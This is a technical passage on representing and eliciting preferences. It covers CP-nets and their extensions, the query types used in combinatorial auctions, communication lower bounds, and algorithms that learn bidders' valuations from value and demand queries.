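The problem's complexity is less clear for acyclic graphs in general. When issues can have any number of parents, the shortest sequence may be exponentially long, so it cannot always serve as a short proof of dominance. Boutilier and colleagues left open whether the problem belongs to NP, and it was still open in 2018, according to Lukasiewicz and Malizia's *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*.

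Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* that testing dominance is PSPACE-complete when the graph can contain cycles. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. The proof translates any problem in a standard planning format into a question about dominance. It treats a row of a table as an action that a robot can take only under certain conditions, and a sequence of improving swaps as a plan.

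These are worst cases, and a program can often cut the search short. One check looks at each issue separately and discards options that can't lie on any path to the target. This check immediately rules out going from fast delivery to slow. *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets* (2017) gives each outcome a numerical rank and uses the ranks to skip branches of the search.

### Ordering queries

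Many applications don't need dominance. A shop that wants to list products from best to worst only has to avoid putting a product above one that dominates it. It can use an ordering query, which tests whether some ranking that satisfies the net places outcome *o* above *o*′. The answer is yes unless *o*′ dominates *o*.

To answer it in an acyclic net, a program looks for issues on which *o* and *o*′ differ but agree on every issue above it in the graph. If *o* has the better option on any of these issues, it can be ranked above *o*′. The test takes time proportional to the number of issues, and it permits at least one of the two orders for any pair of outcomes. For the incomparable contracts, the only such issue is delivery, so the test permits ranking (fast, upfront, warranty) first. It doesn't show that the opposite order is equally acceptable.

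Boutilier and colleagues proved that these one-sided answers are enough to sort any set of outcomes without contradicting the net. Sorting 100 offers takes at most 4,950 quick comparisons, even on graphs where testing dominance is NP-hard. But the buyer can't tell which rankings in the list reflect real preferences and which are arbitrary. The guarantee requires complete tables without ties.

### What CP-nets leave out

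Each row of a CP-net's preference tables compares options on a single issue, so a CP-net can rank outcomes that differ in several issues only through a chain of single-issue swaps. Fargier and Mengin describe a traveller who prefers city 3 to city 1 and, if leaving now, prefers flying to driving, so flying to city 3 is better than driving to city 1. The traveller would also rather fly to city 1 than drive to city 3, but a CP-net can't express this trade-off because any chain of swaps between the two trips would contradict one of the other preferences.

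A CP-net also doesn't record how strong a preference is. The buyer's net doesn't show how much more they would pay for fast delivery, so a mediator can't use it to find the deal with the highest total value.

Even indifference can make a CP-net inconsistent. Suppose the buyer doesn't care about delivery speed but prefers to pay later if delivery is fast and upfront if it is slow. Then (fast, later) is better than (fast, upfront), which is as good as (slow, upfront), which is better than (slow, later), which is as good as (fast, later). So (fast, later) would have to be better than itself. A person can safely express indifference between two options only if the choice between them doesn't affect preferences on other issues.

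Acyclic nets exclude some reasonable preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues mention a diner whose choice of meat or fish depends on the wine and whose choice of wine depends on the dish. The diner has two incomparable favourites, meat with red wine and fish with white. With two yes/no issues, 16 of the 24 possible rankings satisfy some acyclic net, and the other eight follow this diner's pattern. The share of rankings that satisfy an acyclic net falls exponentially as the number of issues grows.

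Allowing cycles removes this restriction, but the tables may then contradict each other. If a buyer wants a warranty exactly when paying later, and wants to pay later exactly when there is no warranty, the improving swaps never end. Checking a net for such contradictions is PSPACE-complete. Boutilier and colleagues prefer to merge the issues in a cycle into a single issue, so that the diner chooses among four combinations of food and wine. They report that natural examples of cycles were hard to find in most domains, because all the issues in a cycle would have to be equally important.

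### Importance, numbers and priorities

TCP-nets, or CP-nets with trade-offs, add statements about which issues matter more. In *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2006) use one kind of arrow for conditional preferences, a second for issues that are always more important than others, and undirected edges for pairs of issues whose relative importance depends on a third. A traveller might care more about the seat than the airline, but only on night flights. If the buyer says that delivery matters more than the warranty, (fast, upfront, warranty) moves above (slow, upfront, no warranty) and the ranking is complete. A buyer with the opposite view can say that the warranty matters more when payment is upfront. In larger problems, TCP-nets may still leave some pairs incomparable (*Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences*, 2021).

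Another approach is to use numerical utilities. Under generalized additive independence, the utility of an outcome is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a small group of issues, and the groups may overlap. Utility graphs, which some mediators use, build on the same idea. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) combines such a sum with a CP-net, so the arrows still show which preferences depend on which. Suppose fast delivery is worth 4 to the buyer, the preferred payment option 2 and the preferred warranty option 1. The eight contracts are then worth 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, with (fast, upfront, warranty) at 4 and (slow, upfront, no warranty) at 3. If fast delivery is worth only 2.5, the second of these contracts is better, at 3 against 2.5. Fast delivery must be worth more than 2, or it would no longer be preferable in every case and the net would be wrong. The forward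 sweep still finds the best outcome, and testing dominance only requires comparing two sums, but someone has to supply the numbers.

Lexicographic preference trees rank outcomes by strict priority, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. The most important issue is at the root. To compare two outcomes, a program moves down the tree to the first issue on which they differ and applies the preference there. Both the preferences and the order of importance can depend on options higher up. In Fargier and Mengin's holiday example, leaving now always beats leaving next month. If the traveller leaves now, a single node ranks all combinations of city and transport, including the trade-off that a CP-net can't express. If the trip is next month, driving comes first, whatever the city. Comparing outcomes takes polynomial time, and the tree ranks every pair if each branch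 covers all the issues and no preference is missing. However, lower issues can never make up for a loss on a higher one. A tree with delivery at the root puts every contract with fast delivery above every contract with slow delivery, no matter how many other issues the contract covers.

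## The questions that can be asked and how many are needed at worst

A bidding language or a CP-net records preferences that someone has already worked out. An auctioneer can instead ask about preferences piece by piece and stop once the best allocation is clear. How much this saves depends on which types of question bidders can answer, and for some valuations no type saves much.

### Types of question

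In the running example, A and B are worth 10 together to the first bidder, C is worth 6 and all three are worth 12. An auctioneer could ask this bidder any of the following:

| Query | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What is AB worth to you? | 10 |
| Marginal value | If you already had AB, what would C add? | 2 |
| Demand | A costs 4, B costs 1 and C costs 3. Which bundle would you choose? | AB |
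| Comparison | Do you prefer AB or C? | AB |
| Bound | What is ABC worth at most? Can you be more precise? | 18, then 14 |
| Rank | Which bundle is your second favourite? | AB |

The answer to the demand query is AB because its utility is 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 4 for all three items and 3 for C. *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002) introduced the bound query for bidders who can estimate a value quickly but need time to make it precise.

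Learning theorists study a related problem, in which a program must identify a hidden function by asking questions about it. In a membership query, the program asks for the function's value on one example it chooses. A value query is a membership query where the example is a bundle. For a CP-net, a membership query asks whether the person prefers one outcome to another. In an equivalence query, the program proposes a complete hypothesis and is either told that it is correct or given an example where it fails. If the program proposed (AB, 10) XOR (C, 6), the first bidder could reply that ABC is worth 12, not 10.

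*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* calls equivalence queries "quite unnatural" in elicitation. A bidder might have to check the hypothesis against every bundle. Elicitation also has a narrower aim than learning, because an auctioneer only needs to find a good allocation, not learn the whole function.

### Value queries against demand queries

Blumrosen and Nisan (2005) proved in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* that a modest number of demand queries with a price on each item can replace a value query. Suppose the auctioneer wants to know what AB is worth to the first bidder, and all values are whole numbers from 0 to 15. The auctioneer makes A free, prices C too high for the bidder to want it, and varies the price of B. The bidder takes B whenever it costs less than it adds to A. The bidder takes B at 7.5, refuses it at 11.5, takes it at 9.5 and refuses it at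 10.5, so B adds exactly 10. Four more questions show that A alone is worth 0, so the pair is worth 10. In general, with *m* items and values of *t* binary digits, replacing one value query takes at most *mt* demand queries. For twenty items and values up to about a million, the limit is 400.

Replacing one demand query can take a very large number of value queries. For example, a bidder might value twenty items at 2 each, except that one secret set of ten is worth 22 instead of 20. A rival values every bundle at 2 per item plus 1. The best allocation gives the bidder the secret set, for a total of 43, and no other allocation exceeds 41. One demand query at 2.1 per item finds the secret set, which costs 21 and is the only bundle worth buying. A value query can test only one of the 184,756 sets of ten, so in the worst case the auctioneer has to ask about all but one.

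An auctioneer who gave up the search here would lose less than 5% of the value. Demand queries also give better guarantees when the auctioneer accepts an approximate answer. Blumrosen and Nisan describe an auction in which the auctioneer asks each bidder for the bundle with the highest value per item, gives the best of these bundles to the bidder who named it, and repeats the process with the remaining items and bidders. Finally, the auctioneer checks whether giving everything to one bidder would be better. In the running example, this auction finds the best allocation by giving A to the second bidder, at 7 per item, and then C to the first, at 6.

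With *n* bidders, this auction needs only polynomially many demand queries and always achieves at least 1/*n* or 1/(4√*m*) of the highest total, whichever is larger. This guarantee is weak (one-fortieth for 50 bidders and 100 items), but no method with polynomial communication can guarantee much more. With polynomially many value queries, the best possible guarantee is only on the order of (log *m*)/*m* of the highest total.

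Comparison queries alone can't find the best allocation, because they don't compare one bidder's values with another's. If all the first bidder's values were ten times as large, that bidder would answer every comparison the same way, but the best allocation would now give that bidder all three items.

Demand queries also have limits. *Exponential communication inefficiency of demand queries* constructs a class of two-bidder auctions in which some method finds the best allocation using a number of bits of communication proportional to the number of items. In the same auctions, guaranteeing more than the value of giving everything to one bidder takes exponentially many demand queries.

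### Why no question is good enough for every valuation

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that with *m* items, any method that always finds the best allocation must sometimes communicate at least 2^*m* − 1 numbers, as many as one bidder's complete valuation contains. The theorem holds for every type of question, even when all bidders answer honestly.

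The proof gives the first bidder a rival for whom every division of the items is equally good. If the first bidder's valuation is *v* and M is the set of all items, the rival's valuation is

*v*′(S) = *v*(M) − *v*(M without S).

However the items are divided, the two bidders' values add up to *v*(M). In the running example, the rival values C at 2, each of A, B and AB at 6, and any other non-empty bundle at 12, so every division is worth 12. If AB were worth 11 to the first bidder instead of 10, the best division would give that bidder AB. If it were worth 9, any other division would be better. Even a small error about any bundle's value could therefore lead the auctioneer to choose the wrong division.

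Suppose that two different valuations, *v* and *w*, led to the same exchange of messages when each was paired with its own rival. A bidder's messages depend only on their own valuation and the messages so far, so the exchange would also be the same if *v* were paired with *w*'s rival or *w* with *v*'s. All four pairings would then end in the same allocation. Let S be the bundle the first bidder receives. When *v* is paired with *w*'s rival, the total value is *w*(M) + *v*(S) − *w*(S), so S must maximize *v*(S) − *w*(S). When *w* is paired with *v*'s rival, S must minimize the same difference. Both can hold only if the difference is the same for every bundle. It is 0 for the empty bundle, so *v* and *w* would have to be identical. Different valuations must therefore produce different exchanges of messages.

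Nisan and Segal also showed that any method that finds the best allocation, even one that never uses prices, must reveal enough information to construct prices that support that allocation. At these prices, every bidder likes their own bundle best. The prices may differ between bidders, and the price of a bundle need not equal the sum of its items' prices.

The bidders may have to communicate a great deal even if a somewhat worse allocation is acceptable. With two bidders, selling all the items as a single lot guarantees half of the highest possible total value. To guarantee more, the bidders must sometimes send at least "*m* choose *m*/2" bits, where *m* is the number of items. For 40 items, Nisan and Segal put this at about 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing.

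### Valuations that need fewer questions

The theorem concerns methods that must work for every valuation, but auctioneers can do much better if they know that the valuations have some structure. One such structure is a strict form of substitutes, where raising the price of one item never makes a bidder drop another. Prices on single items can then support the best allocation, and polynomially many demand queries can find it. An algorithm sets item prices and a target utility for each bidder, then queries each bidder for their favourite bundle at those prices. If a bundle gives its bidder more utility than the target, the algorithm uses that bundle to correct the prices and targets. The ellipsoid method, a standard linear programming technique, needs only polynomially many corrections.

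A wider family of valuations has diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more value to a bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. Finding the best allocation still takes exponential communication, but a procedure that takes *nm* answers guarantees at least half of the highest total value. The auctioneer goes through the items in a fixed order and gives each to the bidder who reports the highest marginal value for it.

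If the items are identical, an auction can find the exact optimum from only about *m* numbers per bidder, and it can get within any fixed percentage of the optimum using a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of *m*. For several other restricted families, a program can learn the whole valuation from polynomially many questions.

Typical cases may also be easier than the worst case. Nisan and Segal constructed probability distributions for which even the average amount of communication is exponential, but they don't claim that these distributions are realistic.

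### Asking only what could change the allocation

Conen and Sandholm proposed that the auctioneer choose each question in the light of earlier answers. In the version that Hudson and Sandholm tested, a program stores a lower and an upper bound on each bidder's value for each bundle, together with a list of allocations that could still be best. After every answer, it uses free disposal to tighten other bounds. It then deletes any allocation that can't beat one still on the list. Applied to the two bidders in the example, it might ask for the five values that are enough to prove that 13 is the best total:

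| Question | Answer | Allocations left |
|---|---|---|
| What is ABC worth to the first bidder? | 12 | 8 |
| What is ABC worth to the second bidder? | 7 | 7 |
| What is A worth to the second bidder? | 7 | 5 |
| What is BC worth to the first bidder? | 6 | 4 |
| What is BC worth to the second bidder? | 0 | 1 |

The third answer also shows that B and C add nothing to A for the second bidder, so the program deletes the two allocations that give that bidder A and one other item. The fourth answer rules out giving everything to the first bidder, and the fifth rules out the other three alternatives. If the program had asked the first bidder about AB fourth, it could not have deleted any allocations after that answer and would have needed a sixth question.

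The program stops when only one allocation is left or when all the remaining allocations are known to be equally good. A patent text, *Preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, also allows it to stop when the remaining allocations are close enough in value.

Another of Conen and Sandholm's methods uses rank queries. It starts with every bidder's favourite bundle and works down through the combinations in order of total value until it reaches one without overlaps. In the example, the combinations worth 19 and 17 all give A to both bidders. The next total is 13, from giving C to the first bidder and A to the second. The search becomes less effective as bidders are added, because more of the combinations overlap.

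### How many questions selective elicitation saves

Hudson and Sandholm proved that some shortest series of value queries always includes every bidder's value for the full set of items, so the auctioneer can ask for those values first without wasting a query. They also proved that asking value queries in random order saves queries on average whenever fewer than all of them are enough. If *q* of the *Q* possible queries are enough, the expected number asked is at most (*Q* + 1)*q*/(*q* + 1). In the running example, *q* = 5 and *Q* = 14, so the bound is 12.5.

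No deterministic policy saves questions in every case where a saving is possible. Suppose two bidders each value a pair of items, A and B, at 10. To rule out giving A to the first bidder and B to the second, the auctioneer must show that these two values total at most 10. If either value is 0, it is enough on its own. A deterministic policy fixes which value the auctioneer asks for first, and in some auction that value is 3 and the other is 0, so the auctioneer has to ask for both. The same can happen with the opposite split, in which case the auctioneer asks all six possible questions when four would have been enough.

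Hudson and Sandholm compared policies on randomly generated valuations that respected free disposal, with ten auctions for each setting. Purely random questioning used nearly all the possible value queries. The program needed far fewer when it still chose at random but asked a bidder about a bundle only if some allocation on its list gave that bidder that bundle. With two bidders and ten items, this policy used about 17% of the 2,046 possible queries. The share kept falling as the number of items grew, and it stayed level or fell as the number of bidders grew in four-item auctions.

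More elaborate rules did not always reduce the number of queries. Conen and Sandholm's original policy was to ask about the bundle that appeared in the most remaining allocations. Depending on how it broke ties, it used either every possible query or about half of them.

These results show that selective questioning can work, but not that it is practical for large auctions. With ten items, asking for 17% of the valuations still meant about 180 per bidder. The program also listed every possible allocation, and two bidders and 30 items give more than a billion. Real valuations weren't available, so the savings for actual bidders could be larger or smaller.

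### Fewer questions or less effort

The number of questions is a poor measure of the work involved if some are harder to answer than others. Hudson and Sandholm therefore also assigned costs to the answers. An exact value cost 1 and a comparison 0.1. For bound queries, making either the upper or the lower bound exact cost 1, and rougher bounds cost less. The average costs with two bidders were:

| Questions | Items | Cost | Cost of complete answers |
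|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 361 | 2,046 |
| Value and comparison | 10 | 324 | 2,046 |
| Bound | 8 | 230 | 1,020 |
| Bound and comparison | 8 | 172 | 1,020 |

The policy in the second row alternates between value queries and comparisons, so its total of 324 means roughly 295 of each, with a comparison counted as 10% of a value query. Bidders answer about 590 questions instead of 361. They save effort only if a comparison takes less than about 23% of the work of a valuation, and the experiment assumed the 10% figure rather than measuring it.

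Even one value query can be difficult to answer. *Constructing and Clearing Combinatorial Auctions Using Preference Elicitation* (Smith, Sandholm and Simmons, 2002) studies exchanges in which robots trade tasks. A robot may have to solve a hard planning problem to price one bundle.

A demand query counts as one question, even though answering it may require a search through all 2^*m* bundles. Blumrosen and Nisan place no limit on the bidders' computing power. In the example with the secret set of ten, one demand query is enough only because the bidder can identify that set. Rank queries are even harder to answer, and Hudson and Sandholm consider them somewhat unrealistic because a bidder would probably have to value and sort every bundle.

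A question can also be too long. Some auctions set prices for bundles rather than items, and if these prices are written as an XOR list, the list can be as long as an XOR bid. Blumrosen and Nisan found a class of valuations for which such auctions need exponentially long price lists, while auctions with item prices find the best allocation with a polynomial amount of communication.

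## Learning a bidder's valuation exactly from queries

If a bidder's valuation amounts to a short list of atomic bids, a program can use a technique from learning theory to learn the whole valuation from a modest number of questions, avoiding Nisan and Segal's worst case. This works even if the bidder has never written the list down and can only answer questions.

*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* matches value queries with membership queries. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, completed the correspondence by showing that a demand query can serve as an equivalence query if the program derives the prices from its current hypothesis.

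### How a demand query tests a hypothesis

Let *v* be the bidder's true valuation and *h* the program's hypothesis, an XOR bid made up of the atomic bids found so far. These atomic bids are all correct, but others may be missing. Because only the highest applicable price counts, missing bids can make a bundle's value too low but never too high, so *h*(S) ≤ *v*(S) for every bundle S.

The program now sets the price of every bundle S at *h*(S) and asks the bidder which bundle they would choose, if any. The utility of S is

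*v*(S) − *h*(S),

which is the amount by which the hypothesis undervalues S. If the hypothesis is correct, every bundle has a utility of 0 and the bidder has no reason to buy anything. If it undervalues some bundle, the bidder gains by choosing a bundle of this kind, and that choice is the counterexample an equivalence query would have produced. The bidder never has to check a hypothesis, only to pick from a price list.

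The prices must apply to whole bundles. In the running example, a correct hypothesis prices AB at 10 and each of A and B at 0, which is impossible with item prices.

### The learner for XOR bids

Lahaie and Parkes adapted their learner from a classic algorithm by Dana Angluin for monotone DNF formulas. These are lists of alternatives without the word "not", such as "(A and B) or C". An XOR bid in which every price is 1 is a formula of this kind. The learner works as follows:

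1. Start with an empty list, so that every bundle has a price of 0.
2. Ask the bidder to choose a bundle at the current prices. If they choose nothing, stop.
3. Go through the items in the chosen bundle one by one. Remove an item if the bundle is worth just as much without it.
4. Add what remains, with its value, to the list. Update the prices and return to step 2.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) calls the third step "walking down the hypercube" because each removal moves to a neighbouring, smaller bundle.

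The first bidder in the example values AB at 10, C at 6 and ABC at 12. If the program stores earlier answers, it proceeds like this:

| Round | Prices above zero | Bidder chooses | New value queries | Atomic bid found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ABC | ABC 12, BC 6, AC 6, AB 10 | (ABC, 12) |
| 2 | ABC 12 | AB | B 0, A 0 | (AB, 10) |
| 3 | AB 10, ABC 12 | BC | C 6 | (C, 6) |
| 4 | AB 10, C 6, AC 6, BC 6, ABC 12 | nothing | none | none |

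In the third round, C, AC and BC all have a utility of 6, and the table shows the case where the bidder names BC. The program drops B because C alone has the same utility.

Step 3 always ends with a real atomic bid. Under free disposal, an item the bundle needed early in the process is still needed after later removals, so removing any item from the final bundle lowers its value. An XOR bid gives a bundle this property only if that exact bundle is on the list. The atomic bid must also be new, because otherwise the hypothesis would not have undervalued the bundle that the bidder chose.

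With *k* atomic bundles and *m* items, the learner needs at most *k* demand queries and *km* value queries, plus a final demand query to confirm the result. This saves nothing with three items, where the program queried all seven values, as many as a complete statement contains, and also made four demand queries. With ten items and three atomic bundles, the limit is 30 value queries and four demand queries, while a complete statement would need values for 1,023 non-empty bundles.

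Value queries alone would not be enough. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* illustrates this with an example of Angluin's, which can be set up with ten pairs of shoes. The bidder will pay 1 for any matching pair, and also for one secret bundle that contains a single shoe from each pair. A value query on any bundle with a matching pair reveals nothing new, so the program has to guess among 1,024 possible secret bundles, which takes at least 512 queries on average. The XOR learner needs at most 220 value queries and 12 demand queries. Once it has found the ten pairs, it charges 1 for each, and the secret bundle is the only one the bidder still wants at its price.

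Lahaie and Parkes have in mind bidders who can answer questions about particular bundles but would struggle to express their preferences in the auctioneer's language. A bidder who could write down the list of atomic bids could send it in a single message and would not need queries.

### An auction built around the learners

An auctioneer could run a separate learner for every bidder and then compute the best allocation. Lahaie and Parkes instead connect the learners so that the auction can end sooner:

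1. Each learner questions its bidder until it needs an equivalence query, and then submits its current hypothesis.
2. The auctioneer computes the best allocation for these hypotheses, along with prices that support it.
3. Each bidder says whether they are satisfied with their bundle at their own prices. A dissatisfied bidder names a bundle they like better.
4. If everyone is satisfied, the auction ends. Otherwise the learners of the dissatisfied bidders update their hypotheses, and the process repeats.

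A dissatisfied bidder always exposes an error. Suppose the auctioneer offers a bundle S at prices *p*, and the bidder prefers S′. The auctioneer chose the prices so that S would be a favourite according to the hypothesis, so

*h*(S) − *p*(S) ≥ *h*(S′) − *p*(S′).

But the bidder's answer means that

*v*(S′) − *p*(S′) > *v*(S) − *p*(S).

The two statements would contradict each other if the hypothesis were right about both bundles, so it must be wrong about at least one. The learner can find a counterexample by asking for the values of S and S′.

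When everyone is satisfied, the auction has reached a competitive equilibrium. Each bidder likes their own bundle best at their own prices, and no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue at these prices. The auctioneer can guarantee the second condition without knowing the true valuations, because it depends only on the prices. Together, the two conditions prove that no other allocation has a higher total value. Total value equals the bidders' utilities plus the seller's revenue, because the payments cancel, and no other allocation would increase any bidder's utility or the seller's revenue at these prices.

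This proof doesn't require the hypotheses to be correct, so the auction can stop before the auctioneer has learned the valuations. Suppose the second bidder would pay only 1 for A instead of 7. After one round, the hypotheses are (ABC, 12) for the first bidder and (A, 1) for the second. The auctioneer offers the first bidder ABC for 1 and every smaller bundle for free, and charges the second bidder 1 for any bundle that contains A. The first bidder gets a utility of 11 from ABC, compared with 10 from taking AB for free. The second bidder can't do better than taking nothing. The auction ends although two of the first bidder's three atomic bids are still missing from the hypothesis.

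If the second bidder will pay 7, as in the original example, the auctioneer has to charge the first bidder at least 7 for all three items. That leaves the first bidder a utility of 5, so it would rather have AB for free and, after the next update, C for free. The auction then learns the first bidder's entire valuation. Stronger competition raises the price of the winning bundle, so the auction has to correct errors in the hypothesis that it could otherwise ignore.

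The choice of prices also affects whether the auction can end early. If the auctioneer charged the first bidder the full hypothetical value of 12 for ABC, the bidder would take AB for free, so the auction could not end early even with a rival who pays only 1. Lahaie and Parkes conjectured that lower supporting prices make bidders reveal less.

Lahaie measured how much early stopping saves in simulations with three bidders and 20 items. After each auction ended, the program finished learning the valuations. When it represented valuations as polynomials, this took 17% more value queries if the items were independent and 44% more if nine of the items complemented one another. In the test with XOR bids, it took no additional queries. Lahaie's explanation is that many of the generated valuations were very short, so the auction had already learned nearly all of them.

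### Other kinds of valuation

The same auction works with any learner that uses membership and equivalence queries, and each bidder can have a different learner. The table gives the worst-case limits for *m* items. In the auction, demand queries replace equivalence queries, and two value queries are enough to find the error whenever a bidder is dissatisfied.

| Valuation | Membership (value) queries | Equivalence queries |
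|---|---|---|
| XOR bid with *k* atomic bids | *km* | *k* + 1 |
| Polynomial with *t* terms | (*mt* + 1)(*t*² + 3*t*)/2 | *mt* + 2 |
| 1 for at least *r* of *s* relevant items | none | 8*r*² + 5*s* + 14*sr* ln *m* + 1 |
| Read-once formula | on the order of *m*² | none |
| Toolbox valuation with *t* tasks | on the order of *tm* | none |

The first bidder's valuation, 10*ab* + 6*c* − 4*abc*, is a polynomial with three terms. For ten items and three terms, the polynomial learner may need 279 value queries and 32 equivalence queries, far more than the XOR learner. It is better suited to valuations close to a plain sum. If a bidder values each of twenty items at 1, the polynomial has 20 terms, while the XOR bid has more than a million atomic bids. If the bidder will instead pay 1 for any one item and nothing for more, the XOR bid has 20 atomic bids and the polynomial has more than a million terms.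 Polynomials can also express valuations without free disposal.

Neither representation suits a bidder who will pay 1 for any half of the items. For this case, Lahaie and Parkes suggest WINNOW 2, an algorithm for learning threshold functions that uses only equivalence queries. With twenty items, it needs at most about 9,300 queries, while an XOR bid would need 184,756 atomic bids. The algorithm must be given the number of items the bidder requires, but not which items count towards that number.

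In *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm looked for valuations that a program can learn from value queries alone. One family is read-once formulas, which are trees where each item appears only once. Each branching point takes the sum of its branches (SUM), the highest of them (MAX), or the sum only if none is zero (ALL). For a holiday, a formula could use ALL to require both a flight and a hotel, and MAX to choose the best destination.

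If a formula contains only SUM and MAX, the program asks for the value of each item and each pair, which takes 210 queries for twenty items. Two items' branches meet at a SUM if the pair is worth the sum of its items, and at a MAX if it is worth no more than the better item. The program links every two items that meet at a MAX. The top of the tree is a MAX if the links connect all the items, directly or through others, and a SUM if they don't. Applying the same reasoning to each part reveals the rest of the tree. Formulas that also contain ALL take some extra steps, but the number of queries still grows only with the square of the number of items.

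The first bidder's valuation cannot be written as a read-once formula of this kind. The formula would have to join A and B with an ALL, and combining them with C would then make the full set worth either 10 or 16, not 12.

In a toolbox valuation, each task has a value and requires a particular set of tools, and a bundle is worth the total value of the tasks it makes possible. Boutilier and Hoos's bidder, who wants a machine and materials to process on it, has such a valuation. The program compares the value of the full set of items with the total for the tasks found so far. If the total is lower, a task is missing, and the program isolates it by removing items one by one. With one machine and twenty materials, this takes about 420 value queries, although there are more than two million bundles. The method requires every task to have a positive value. If combinations could also reduce a bundle's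 value, as the term −4*abc* does, gains and losses could cancel out in the full set.

The best allocation can be hard to compute even after the valuations have been learned. For two toolbox bidders, Zinkevich and colleagues find it in polynomial time with a standard network-flow method. But for two bidders with read-once formulas, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than half the optimal total value, which selling everything as a single lot already achieves.

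### Learning a valuation and finding the best allocation

Once a program has learned every valuation exactly, it can find the best allocation without further queries, so finding the allocation never takes more queries than exact learning. It can take far fewer. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* shows this with an example in which each bidder has a secret bundle and will pay 1 for any other bundle that is at least as large. With 16 items, learning such a valuation can take at least 11,440 value queries, because the program has to identify the secret bundle.

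Finding the best allocation for two of these bidders takes only eight queries. The program determines the size of the first bidder's secret bundle by binary search, then finds two bundles of that size that the first bidder accepts. It asks the second bidder about the items left over from one of them. If the second bidder refuses, the program can give the first bidder the other accepted bundle and the second bidder the rest, without asking anything more. This satisfies both bidders if the refused bundle was the second bidder's secret bundle. If the refused bundle was too small, no division would satisfy both.

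Random divisions can also find the best allocation when learning the bidders' valuations is hopeless. Suppose two bidders have long lists of wanted bundles, none with more than three items. The best allocation has to give each bidder one particular wanted bundle, and a random division does so with probability at least 1/64. Trying 300 random divisions, with two value queries for each, finds the best allocation more than 99% of the time. These probabilities hold for any number of items, although with 100 items each bidder may want any of 161,700 three-item bundles.

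The comparison turns out differently for approximate learning. Suppose 900 items are arranged in a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns. One bidder will pay 1 for any complete row, and the other will pay 1 for any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so only one bidder can be satisfied. Suppose also that a coin is flipped for each item, and that the row bidder will also pay 1 for the set of all items that came up heads, and the column bidder for the set of all the others. Giving each bidder their set satisfies both, so this is the best allocation. A hypothesis that leaves out these two sets is still right about nearly every bundle, so a program can easily learn a good approximation, but the approximation is useless for choosing the allocation.

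Each bidder in the grid has only 31 atomic bids, but finding the best allocation with value queries and demand queries at item prices takes about 17 million queries on average. The row bidder's secret set contains around half of every row, so at almost any item prices some complete row is cheaper than the secret set, and the bidder answers the demand query with that row. Lahaie and Parkes avoid this problem by using bundle prices. Their learner can charge 1 for every bundle that contains a known row, which leaves the secret set as the bidder's only good choice. Learning both valuations in full then takes at most about 56,000 queries.

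For some valuations, an efficient way to find allocations also provides an efficient way to learn. Suppose a bidder values every bundle at 0 or 1, and a program has a hypothesis about which bundles are worth 1. The program invents a rival who accepts a bundle only if the remaining items are worth 0 to the bidder under the hypothesis. It then looks for an allocation that satisfies both the bidder and the rival. In such an allocation, the bidder's bundle is worth 1 to them but 0 under the hypothesis, so it is a counterexample. If no such allocation exists, the hypothesis correctly identifies every bundle the bidder values at 1. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* proves that for many classes of monotone DNF formulas, a method that finds these allocations with few value queries can also be used to learn the formulas with few value queries.

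*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) applies the same distinction between learning and deciding outside auctions. In its setting, a group has to agree on a lottery over several alternatives, and each member can only accept or reject a proposed lottery.

### Inexact answers and long descriptions

The XOR learner keeps or removes an item depending on whether two values are exactly equal, so small inconsistencies in a bidder's answers can cause errors. Suppose the first bidder has said that BC and AC are each worth 6, but then says that C is worth 5.9. The learner then treats A and B as each adding value to C, and may record (BC, 6), (AC, 6) and (C, 5.9) instead of (C, 6), so that a list of three atomic bids becomes a list of five. Overestimates are harder to correct. If the bidder says that C is worth 8, the learner prices it at 8, the bidder never chooses it, and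 the learner has no step for lowering a recorded value. Budish and Kessler's experiment with students suggests that such errors are likely in practice.

Missing answers are less harmful. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* presents an algorithm that learns monotone DNF formulas exactly even when, on average, half of its membership queries go unanswered. The expected number of queries grows with *km*² rather than *km*. The algorithm also tolerates some errors, provided they all go in the same direction. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) studies the harder case in which an adversary chooses which answers to withhold or falsify.

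Zinkevich and colleagues consider bidders whose valuations only roughly follow a read-once formula with SUM and MAX. If the formula is always off by less than δ, their algorithm learns an approximation whose error on a bundle of *s* items is less than 6δ*s* + δ. If the formula is off by less than $1, for example, the error on a bundle of ten items is guaranteed only to be less than $61. The guarantee is weak because the errors on individual items can add up.

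All of these learners also need a valuation that is short in the chosen language. Lahaie tested this on three bidders whose valuations were OR bids with 15 atomic bids each. In *A Modular Framework for Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, Lahaie and Parkes report that when the atomic bundles were small, an auction with XOR learners had not finished after 24 hours, while one with polynomial learners took less than a minute. XOR did well when the bundles were large, and both languages did poorly for some sizes in between. A learner also exists for OR, the obvious language for these valuations, but its demand queries state prices as OR bids, and bidders have no efficient general way to find their best bundle at such prices.

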